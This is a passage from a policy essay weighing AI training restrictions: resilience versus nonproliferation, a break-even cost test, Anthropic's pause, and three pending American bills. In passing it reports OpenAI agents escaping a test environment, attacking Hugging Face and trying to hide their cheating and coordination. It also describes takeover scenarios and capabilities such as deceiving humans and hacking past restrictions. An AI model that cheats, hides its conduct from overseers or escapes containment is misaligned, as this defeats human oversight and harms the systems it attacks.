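Howard also warned that enforcement would mean monitoring personal computers, because gamers could pool their graphics cards over the internet. A million gaming cards could in theory perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks, but home connections are far too slow to keep them working together at that speed. For now, a high limit can be enforced without monitoring personal computers.

Howard's case for waiting has held up less well. He wrote "We have time," citing an estimate that the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 was below 1%. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably be able to take over AI research entirely during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed it down. They could be wrong too, but a legislature can no longer assume that it has decades to act.

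### Strengthening society's defences

Narayanan and Kapoor share Howard's dislike of central control, but their argument depends less on ordinary people being good. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares two strategies. Nonproliferation limits who can get powerful AI, through licences, export controls or bans on open models. Resilience makes society better at preventing, surviving and repairing damage, whoever has the AI.

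They prefer resilience partly because nonproliferation depends on a single barrier. If someone steals the weights or finds a cheaper training method, the barrier fails, and a country that relied on it has few other defences. If everyone uses the same few approved models, a flaw in one also affects many products at once.

They also object on principle that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and experts do disagree about AI catastrophe. This is a serious objection to a ban, but it also applies to allowing large training runs. Someone who thinks that those runs could kill them is not obviously unreasonable, and a government that allows the runs is acting on the controversial belief that they are safe enough, so neither side can claim that its policy is neutral.

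Kapoor and Narayanan give examples of resilience in a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Governments could improve screening of synthetic DNA orders, pay people to report software flaws, and help hospitals, schools and power grids test their security. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Attackers could freely use these tools, but defenders used them too, and software became safer. In their view, restricting AI gains at most a few months before open models catch up.

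The essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who supports stronger government action because AI's abilities can surprise even its developers. It is hard to prepare for an attack that nobody has thought of. Resilience measures can partly help, since backups let a hospital restore its records whatever destroyed them, but no similar general-purpose protection exists against a new disease.

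The breaches of 2026 partly support both sides. *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that unreliable systems would fail in unimportant settings before anyone trusted them with important ones. OpenAI's agents did fail in a test, but the test environment did not contain them. However, the damage was small and the victims recovered, as supporters of resilience would expect.

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Hospitals and power companies cannot replace their old systems that quickly, so a delay of a few months would be valuable to them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, but they also admit that the American government is bad at the patient, ordinary work that resilience requires. If a legislature limited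 training and then failed to fund the defences, it would waste the time it had gained by restricting freedom.

### Stopping altogether

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a worldwide halt. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow an AI's goals through training rather than designing them, and cannot check the result. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful could end up pursuing a different goal that only happened to fit its training.

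They also argue that if such a system were much more intelligent than people, it would take the resources it wanted and win any conflict, and that although engineers usually learn from failures, here the first failure would kill everyone. They therefore want a treaty that puts even small groups of advanced chips under supervision, with a limit perhaps as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. Under their proposal, states would enforce the treaty by bombing a data centre if necessary.

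The certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's title is the hardest part of their argument to accept, because each step is possible but the conclusion needs all of them to hold. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help to find out. Their example is an asteroid that, in early 2025, had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and more observations could settle which. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that astronomers can watch an asteroid without bringing it closer, but the only conclusive test of a superintelligent AI is to build one.

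A person can support a halt without sharing their certainty. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who has to stop, not just slow to 50. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until security and alignment are much better.

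In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a halt. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts that safe development is possible more than he argues for it. As the head of an AI company, Amodei also has a stake in the answer.

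The first reason is the strongest, but it counts mainly against stopping alone. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research at once, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and kept racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. The plan depends on the United States being able to tell whether a Chinese refusal is real or a bargaining position before that lead is gone.

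### A break-even test

These arguments differ partly because their authors imagine different numbers. A simple test makes the numbers explicit. Restrict if

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance of a catastrophe without the law, r is the fraction of that chance the law removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the law, including the freedom and benefits people give up.

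The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose L is $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's yearly output. The middle column below assumes that the law's cost, C, is $0.3 trillion. The last column adds the cost of delay. If the law delayed by one year a technology that would have added 1% to world output, C would be nearer $1.2 trillion.

| Share of the risk removed (r) | p must exceed, if C = $0.3 trillion | p must exceed, if C = $1.2 trillion |
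|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 100% | No value is high enough |

The table shows that how much a law reduces the risk of catastrophe (r) matters as much as how likely catastrophe is (p), though public argument is mostly about p. Someone who thinks catastrophe quite likely should still oppose a law that hardly reduces that risk.

A law can make r negative. In a discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), commenter Roger Dearnaley supposes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company leads and 60% if a less careful one does. If the careful company stopped alone, the chance of disaster would double from 20% to 40%, so r would be −1. A country that stopped alone could face the same problem.

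### What a six-week pause achieved

Anthropic provided some evidence on r when Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

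Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its other research. The AI Futures Project put this delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays would not be longer because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which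 is only slightly worse.

A delay is not the same as a reduction in risk, and nobody knows the rate of exchange. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well. Suppose, again only for illustration, that one year removes 30% of the risk and that shorter delays remove a proportional share. With p at 10% and L at $30 trillion, the most that each delay could be worth is:

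| Measure | Estimated delay | r | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in one company's pre-training | 3 days | 0.25% | $7 billion |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 3% | $91 billion |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 10% | $311 billion |
| A full year | 365 days | 30% | $900 billion |

A small step can therefore pass the test if it is cheap enough. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day it announced the pause. This suggests that investors did not think the pause would be expensive, though other news may also have moved the shares.

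The figure of two or three days probably understates what the pause achieved. If Anthropic used the time to make its weights harder to steal, it reduced the risk in a way that a forecast of capabilities does not measure. The pause may also have achieved less than it seems. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders cannot easily determine. Either way, a legislature should not assume that a six-week gap in training gives society six more weeks to prepare.

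### What the test leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. An insurer can estimate the probability of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand from the rules. AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no precise model, so estimates of p are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They are right that the test cannot produce a reliable answer, but it can still expose a bad argument, such as one that needs p to be above 100%.

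The risk of extinction complicates the calculation in a different way. Valuing each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, far less than American agencies use, makes L $8,000 trillion. A law that cost $0.3 trillion and removed 5% of the risk would then be justified if p were above 0.075%. Counting everyone who might ever live makes L so large that the calculation justifies almost any restriction, even on very weak evidence of danger. It is therefore a poor guide to which law to pass, and a ban that merely moved development abroad could increase the risk of extinction.

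The test also adds everyone's gains and losses together, so it would let a government jail an innocent researcher if that lowered the risk enough. Most people think some rights, such as freedom from torture and freedom to criticise the law, should not be traded in this way. The freedom to use ten thousand chips at once is harder to count among these rights. A sensible approach is to rule out certain measures first, whatever their net benefit, and apply the test only to the rest.

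Finally, the officials who enforce a limit may abuse their power. If the chance of serious abuse is q and the damage is A, the law must satisfy

p × r × L > C + q × A

A 1% chance of abuse that costs $10 trillion adds $0.1 trillion to the right-hand side. With r at 0.3 in the first example, p would have to exceed 4.4% instead of 3.3%. The real figure could be much higher for a law that lets officials decide in secret who may train a model.

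### Making a restriction cost less

A drafter can do little about p, but has a good deal of control over C and over the chance of abuse.

*Narrow scope.* Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make a government intervention extraordinary: it acts on predicted harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. A training limit will usually have the first feature and often the second, but a legislature can avoid the third by passing a statute rather than relying on an emergency order. Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. A statute could set such a limit by stating that it gives no power over published research, lawful reading or the movement of researchers.

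If a limit has an expiry date, say after three years, its supporters have to make their case again with newer evidence. Expiry dates have a mixed record. A ban on certain semi-automatic weapons that Congress passed in 1994 ended on schedule ten years later. The part of the Patriot Act that let investigators demand business records was due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept extending it until it lapsed in 2020. A short term also tempts companies to stockpile chips and wait. An expiry date works best if Congress must vote on renewal based on a fresh review of the evidence and cannot renew the limit as a line in a larger bill.

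An independent reviewer outside the enforcing agency should see the agency's secret evidence and report on what the limit has achieved and what harm it has done. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog, found no case in which the mass collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the next year. But in January 2025 President Trump removed the board's Democratic members, which left it too small to do much of its work. Congress could instead give the task to the Government Accountability Office, its own auditor, whose head the president cannot dismiss. For decisions on individual models, Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland expects contested judgements anyway, but would rather the government made them than the companies.

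*Exemptions for small-scale work.* Sixteen H100 chips would take too long to exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, so exempting everyone with that many or fewer would give up very little safety. It would spare homes, schools and most small laboratories from registration and inspection. If this and a narrower scope cut C from $0.3 trillion to $0.1 trillion in the first example, a law that removed only 5% of the risk would be justified if p were above 6.7%, instead of 20%. The exemption will become riskier as small machines gain the ability to train more dangerous models. The statute itself should therefore set the exemption's size, so that officials have to return to the legislature before extending the limit to people's homes.

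## Judging three proposed American laws by these tests

Three bills pending in American legislatures would restrict different things. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI systems with certain abilities. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let developers release very large models only if they take part in a federal testing programme. California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would limit the share of its computing that a large developer may use to build better models.

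| | Superintelligence ban | Risk evaluation | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In Congress since September 2026 | In a Senate committee since September 2025 | In California's legislature since 7 December 2026 |
| Object | Systems with banned abilities; a pause on advanced development | Release without joining federal tests | Share of computing spent on frontier research; early internal use of new models |
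| Limit | Listed abilities; 10²⁵ operations for the pause | 10²⁶ operations | $1 billion a year on frontier research, and a model above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Who is covered | Anyone | Anyone who makes, owns or substantially modifies such a model for commerce | A few large companies |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison; closure of companies | At least $1 million a day | Civil fines per violation per day |
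| Main legal risk | Vague criminal terms | Demands for weights and code without court review | A state's control over computing done elsewhere |
| Enforceability | Fair for the pause, poor for possession | Good for releases, poor for internal models | Weak until outside checks begin in October 2028 |
| Private hardware | Keeping some open models could be a crime | Private running unaffected | Homes unaffected |

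### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced this bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relies heavily on the breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It says that all three companies had promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Some of the industry's staff agree with the sponsors, and Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

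The bill forbids making or deploying a superintelligent system, so it applies to a model before it produces any harmful output. The definition of superintelligence is therefore crucial, and it seems to have changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A separate test covers systems able to plan and carry out actions to disempower humanity.

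Released models arguably meet the "match or exceed" test already. The summary doesn't specify whether to compare them with an average adult, a professional or the best person in each field. Current chatbots can translate between dozens of languages, write working software and solve university mathematics problems, which an average adult cannot do. If the comparison is with the best specialists, the answer varies from field to field, and both sides in a trial could find experts to testify for them.

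The introduced text appears to set a higher threshold. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks, so equalling it would no longer be enough. But somebody would still have to list and count the domains to decide what "most" means, and a developer would have to guess the result before training.

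The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a much broader prohibition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical opinion article, quotes the bill's definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them. Deployment includes use inside a company.

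The first characteristic is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include hacking into computers by getting around restrictions, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Reason points out that the sponsors themselves have described today's models as able to hack and to automate research. OpenAI's agents also seem able to deceive humans, since they tried to hide their cheating and coordination during the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

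Read literally, the bill might prohibit leading models that existed before Congress saw it. A narrower reading is also reasonable. After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. These provisions would have little purpose if every leading model were already illegal. Casar has also said that the bill would not pause all AI, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A judge might therefore interpret the six characteristics narrowly, but a developer who relied on that interpretation would risk 20 years in prison.

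#### Could a home user go to prison?

The 10²⁵ figure defines which systems the pause covers. The ban on possession depends on what a system can do, so it could cover a small model.

Suppose a student downloads an open-weight model to help with programming, and the model can also find and exploit flaws in software. If that ability counts as the hacking characteristic, the student possesses a banned system. Reason reports that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. Release notes promoting the model's score on a hacking test could be enough to show that the student knew of the risk. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has no copy of the weights and is in much less legal danger, although a very literal prosecutor might argue that paying for a subscription "funds" the system.

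Courts sometimes refuse to apply a criminal law this literally. Carol Anne Bond spread irritating chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the rival burned her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under a 1998 law that implements the chemical weapons treaty and defines "chemical weapon" very broadly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out her conviction, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she used a chemical weapon. The student could similarly argue that nobody would call a laptop program superintelligent. But the argument is weaker for a "precursor", which ordinarily means something less than the finished thing.

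Congress could remove most of this danger by dropping possession from the offence or by requiring proof that the person knew what the system could do. The sponsors compare their maximum sentence to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law punishes making or keeping an atomic weapon more harshly than their proposal would, with a minimum of 25 years, but it covers only people who act knowingly, and an atomic weapon is hard to mistake for something else.

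#### The pause and its cost

The pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. It would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which leaves its length largely to the president, who could prolong it by leaving posts empty or shorten it by issuing minimal rules within weeks. The replacement for the American pathogen policy was due in 120 days and took more than 14 months, even though it involved no new department. A fixed end date, which Congress could vote to extend, would be safer.

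The pause would be easier to enforce than the rest of the bill. A company needs roughly 790 H100 chips for a year to reach the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and chip sellers and cloud companies would have records of them. Apertus, at 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall just below the limit. The police would have to search homes to find forbidden models on home computers.

Having trained only on public data would not be a defence under the bill, except perhaps where weapons are concerned. For weapons, the bill refers to "uplift", which usually means help beyond what someone could get elsewhere, including from public sources.

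A free-speech challenge would probably focus on the requirement to get approval before release, and on the characteristics that a regulator can judge only by reading a model's answers, such as deception. A home user could add a claim based on the right to keep material privately, though it is uncertain whether that right extends to weights. Montana's right-to-compute law would not help, since it does not bind Congress.

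Whether the bill would do more good than harm depends greatly on how courts read the precursor ban. A pause on better models delays benefits, and a ban that reached existing models would also take away tools people use every day. The reduction in risk would be limited if other countries carried on. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on an international ban, but the American pause would not depend on one. Casar told Roll Call that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to this. The Alliance for Secure AI, which favours an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

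According to Fortune, the bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. If it has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems.

That would be narrower but not much easier to define. Reason notes that the present bill uses the term once without defining it. According to the article, the evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. A skinny bill would have to specify whether that speed-up is already too much and who measures it.

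### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Josh Hawley, the Republican who proposed the import ban on Chinese AI, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced this bill on 29 September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. The sponsors want Congress to base later rules on the test results. According to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025), the programme would track concerns about national security, civil liberties and labour protections.

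The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) forbids a developer to deploy a covered system unless the developer takes part in the testing programme and hands over whatever the department needs and requests, which may include code, training data and weights. The developer does not have to wait for the tests to finish, and there is no pass mark, so a company that cooperated could release a model that had failed every test. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a stronger requirement than the bill's text contains, namely that developers submit models for testing before they reach the market.

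The energy secretary might argue that a developer who releases a model halfway through the tests is not taking part. But the bill does not give the secretary power to impose a waiting period. There might also be no programme to join for up to 90 days after enactment, and on a strict reading nobody could release a covered model until one existed. Adding a sentence to the bill would solve either problem.

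Training remains lawful, and so does internal use, because "deploy" means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. The ban would not have applied to the research models that OpenAI was testing in July. The duty to take part in the programme might have applied if those models were above the threshold, since the bill counts a person who takes steps towards a training run as a developer. Even this is unclear, because a covered system is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company could say that it has no such system until the run passes that total.

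The bill contains another definition of superintelligence that includes the phrase "match or exceed". The phrase does little harm here, because a system must have all three listed characteristics, including long autonomous operation and a possible capacity to modify itself in ways that could escape control, and no penalty depends on the definition. Nor does any penalty depend on the bill's very broad definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", which covers any behaviour contrary to instructions, such as a chatbot writing 300 words when asked for 200. Testers can work with loose definitions because they are collecting information, but a criminal law must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids.

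#### Fines and demands for information

The minimum fine of $1 million a day adds up to $365 million a year, which is less than 4% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion but would ruin almost anyone smaller. A person who substantially modifies a covered model for use in interstate commerce counts as a developer, and publishing an open-source version counts as deployment. A hobbyist who fine-tuned a very large open model and uploaded the result for commercial use without joining the programme could therefore owe the same minimum daily fine as Google.

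The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 in cash from a man whose offence was failing to declare it when leaving the country. The amendment might well protect the hobbyist too, but setting a smaller fine for individuals would be simpler. The ban does not apply to someone who only runs the model privately, because that is not deployment.

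The free-speech risk is lower than for a licence, since no official may refuse a release because of a model's outputs. The demands for information are more open to legal challenge, because the bill has no procedure for asking a court to review a demand before the fines start. The Supreme Court struck down the Los Angeles rule on hotel registers for the same fault. The demands could also cover trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Court treated trade secrets as property but allowed the government to require them as a condition of selling a product, so long as the company knew beforehand how officials might use them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no rules on confidentiality or on how the department must store weights, though a department with copies of every leading model would be an obvious target for spies.

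Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, says the bill is effectively regulation and predicts that it would become an active regulatory scheme. The prediction is plausible, because within 360 days the secretary would have to recommend permanent oversight, including licensing requirements and proposals for monitoring hardware. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. Congress would still have to pass any of these measures, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

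According to the same post, the bill provides no new money, which is a more serious weakness than the risk of growth. The department would have to match the methods of sophisticated attackers out of its existing budget. The bill would also miss many models, since most of Anthropic's 2026 releases took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The secretary may propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

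By the break-even test, the bill has a low cost and probably removes only a little risk directly. Its main benefit would be better evidence for the next decision, which has some value to people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action after the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill too lapses on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

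### California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act

State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on 7 December 2026, with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, among its sponsors. The bill aims to make sure that AI safety keeps pace with innovation, according to his office's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. It restricts how a company divides its computing between uses, but doesn't forbid any particular model or training run.

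The most detailed account comes from supporters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, disclose that they advised the Secure AI Project, another of its sponsors. By their account, two limits would begin on 1 April 2027 for developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP:

- a cap on the percentage of computing that goes to frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents doing research;
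- a waiting period after the weights of a frontier model last changed, during which the company may train, test and sell the model or use it for safety and security, but may not use it to automate frontier research.

The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank for now.

A percentage cap works differently from a cap on FLOP. If R is the computing spent on frontier research, E is everything else and f is the permitted share, then

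R ≤ f × E / (1 − f)

If f is 40%, a company may use at most two-thirds as much computing for research as for everything else. A company that uses 60 units of computing for research and 40 for customers and safety could comply by cutting research to about 27 units or by expanding the rest to 90. The cap therefore slows a company most when it cannot quickly find new customers or more chips, and it permits more research as the business grows. A company that had spent a billion dollars but had not yet sold anything could do research only in proportion to its safety work.

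This may be why one OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, worries about the bill's fractional caps but supports other provisions (Mowshowitz, 2026). *RTFB*, which describes Roon's view, also reports that other staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind welcomed the bill. Mowshowitz endorses it too, but a year earlier would have withheld support for fear that officials would apply such a law badly or too aggressively.

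#### Ways round the limits

Lifland and colleagues openly describe loopholes in a bill they support. Models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP are exempt from the waiting period and perhaps in practice from the cap. Training methods improve so fast that a new model below that limit may already be better than the older, larger model a company would have to use while it waited. A large developer is also allowed to sell its newest model immediately, so start-ups could use it for AI research and the results might get back to the developer.

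The share is also hard to measure. The bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to count them, so a company could assign its research to whichever chips make the reported share smallest. It could also describe an experiment as safety work, sometimes honestly, because much research serves both purposes.

Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that developers would have to publish monthly figures for risk reduction, research and customer service, subject to independent verification. According to Lifland and colleagues, that verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not audit the companies itself in the meantime. Until then, the state would depend on honest reports and whistleblowers. The attorney general could seek court orders and fines for each violation per day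 of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue (also left blank), whichever is higher.

#### A state limit on computing elsewhere

SB 27 treats all covered developers alike, whatever their models output, which helps it against a free-speech challenge. A court might still object that the burden falls on a handful of companies, as the burden of Minnesota's ink tax did, and it would probably defer less to California than to Congress. The reports would include staff surveys on how much AI helps with their work, and a duty to publish those should be fairly easy to defend because the answers are mostly factual.

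A harder question is whether California can regulate training in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let the state ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though farmers outside California raised nearly all of the pigs. But that law applied to meat sold in California, while SB 27 would limit calculations that may take place in Texas or Tennessee, before customers have seen the model. California could answer that several of the companies are headquartered in the state and decide there how to use their chips. The federal government may also oppose the law, since the president ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

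From July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways, or require a minimum amount of computing for safety. This would let officials react faster than legislators, but it would also give them broad power over the research plans of a few competing companies. The legislature should at least list the dangers that justify using this power and let companies appeal to a court.

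Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain a year or so of delay, on a quite optimistic estimate. Under the illustrative figures from the earlier break-even test, a delay that long would justify a high cost. If the exemption for smaller models stays, the delay could be far shorter. The law would hardly affect households and universities, because few of them spend a billion dollars on AI.

California's legislature starts its main work on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Ordinary state statutes take effect the following January, so limits that start in April would need an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote in both houses. Lifland and colleagues fear that even April could be too late.

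### Lawsuits that seek to halt development

Without waiting for legislation, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, asking for a halt to the development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. In its case against OpenAI, Florida has asked only for an order against developing new models without independent safeguards.

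A legislature may act on a prediction, but a judge has to find that the defendant is breaking an existing law or is likely to be. Executives' warnings are useful evidence that the danger is real, but they don't by themselves show that training a model is an unfair business practice. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must also have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court made this easier for organisations to show by accepting that staff time spent countering a practice can count. Californian judges may still decline such a case if it would require them to settle complicated economic policy, and whether an industry should stop is a very complicated question of that kind.

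A court order would bind only the companies in the case and those acting with them. Competitors that nobody had sued and developers abroad could carry on, and the defendants would have reason to complain that they had fallen behind both. A statute can cover everyone within the legislature's reach, including companies that do not exist yet. The judge would also face the same drafting problem as Sanders and Casar, because an order against "advanced" development has to be specific enough for the companies to know what would put them in contempt of court. If training or releasing a model counts as speech, an order forbidding it in advance is a prior restraint.

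Courts have some advantages. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, change it when the facts change, and make executives hand over documents and testify under oath. A company may also agree in a settlement to terms that a legislature could not lawfully impose. But the public has no vote on such terms, and judges in Florida and California could order the same company to do different things.
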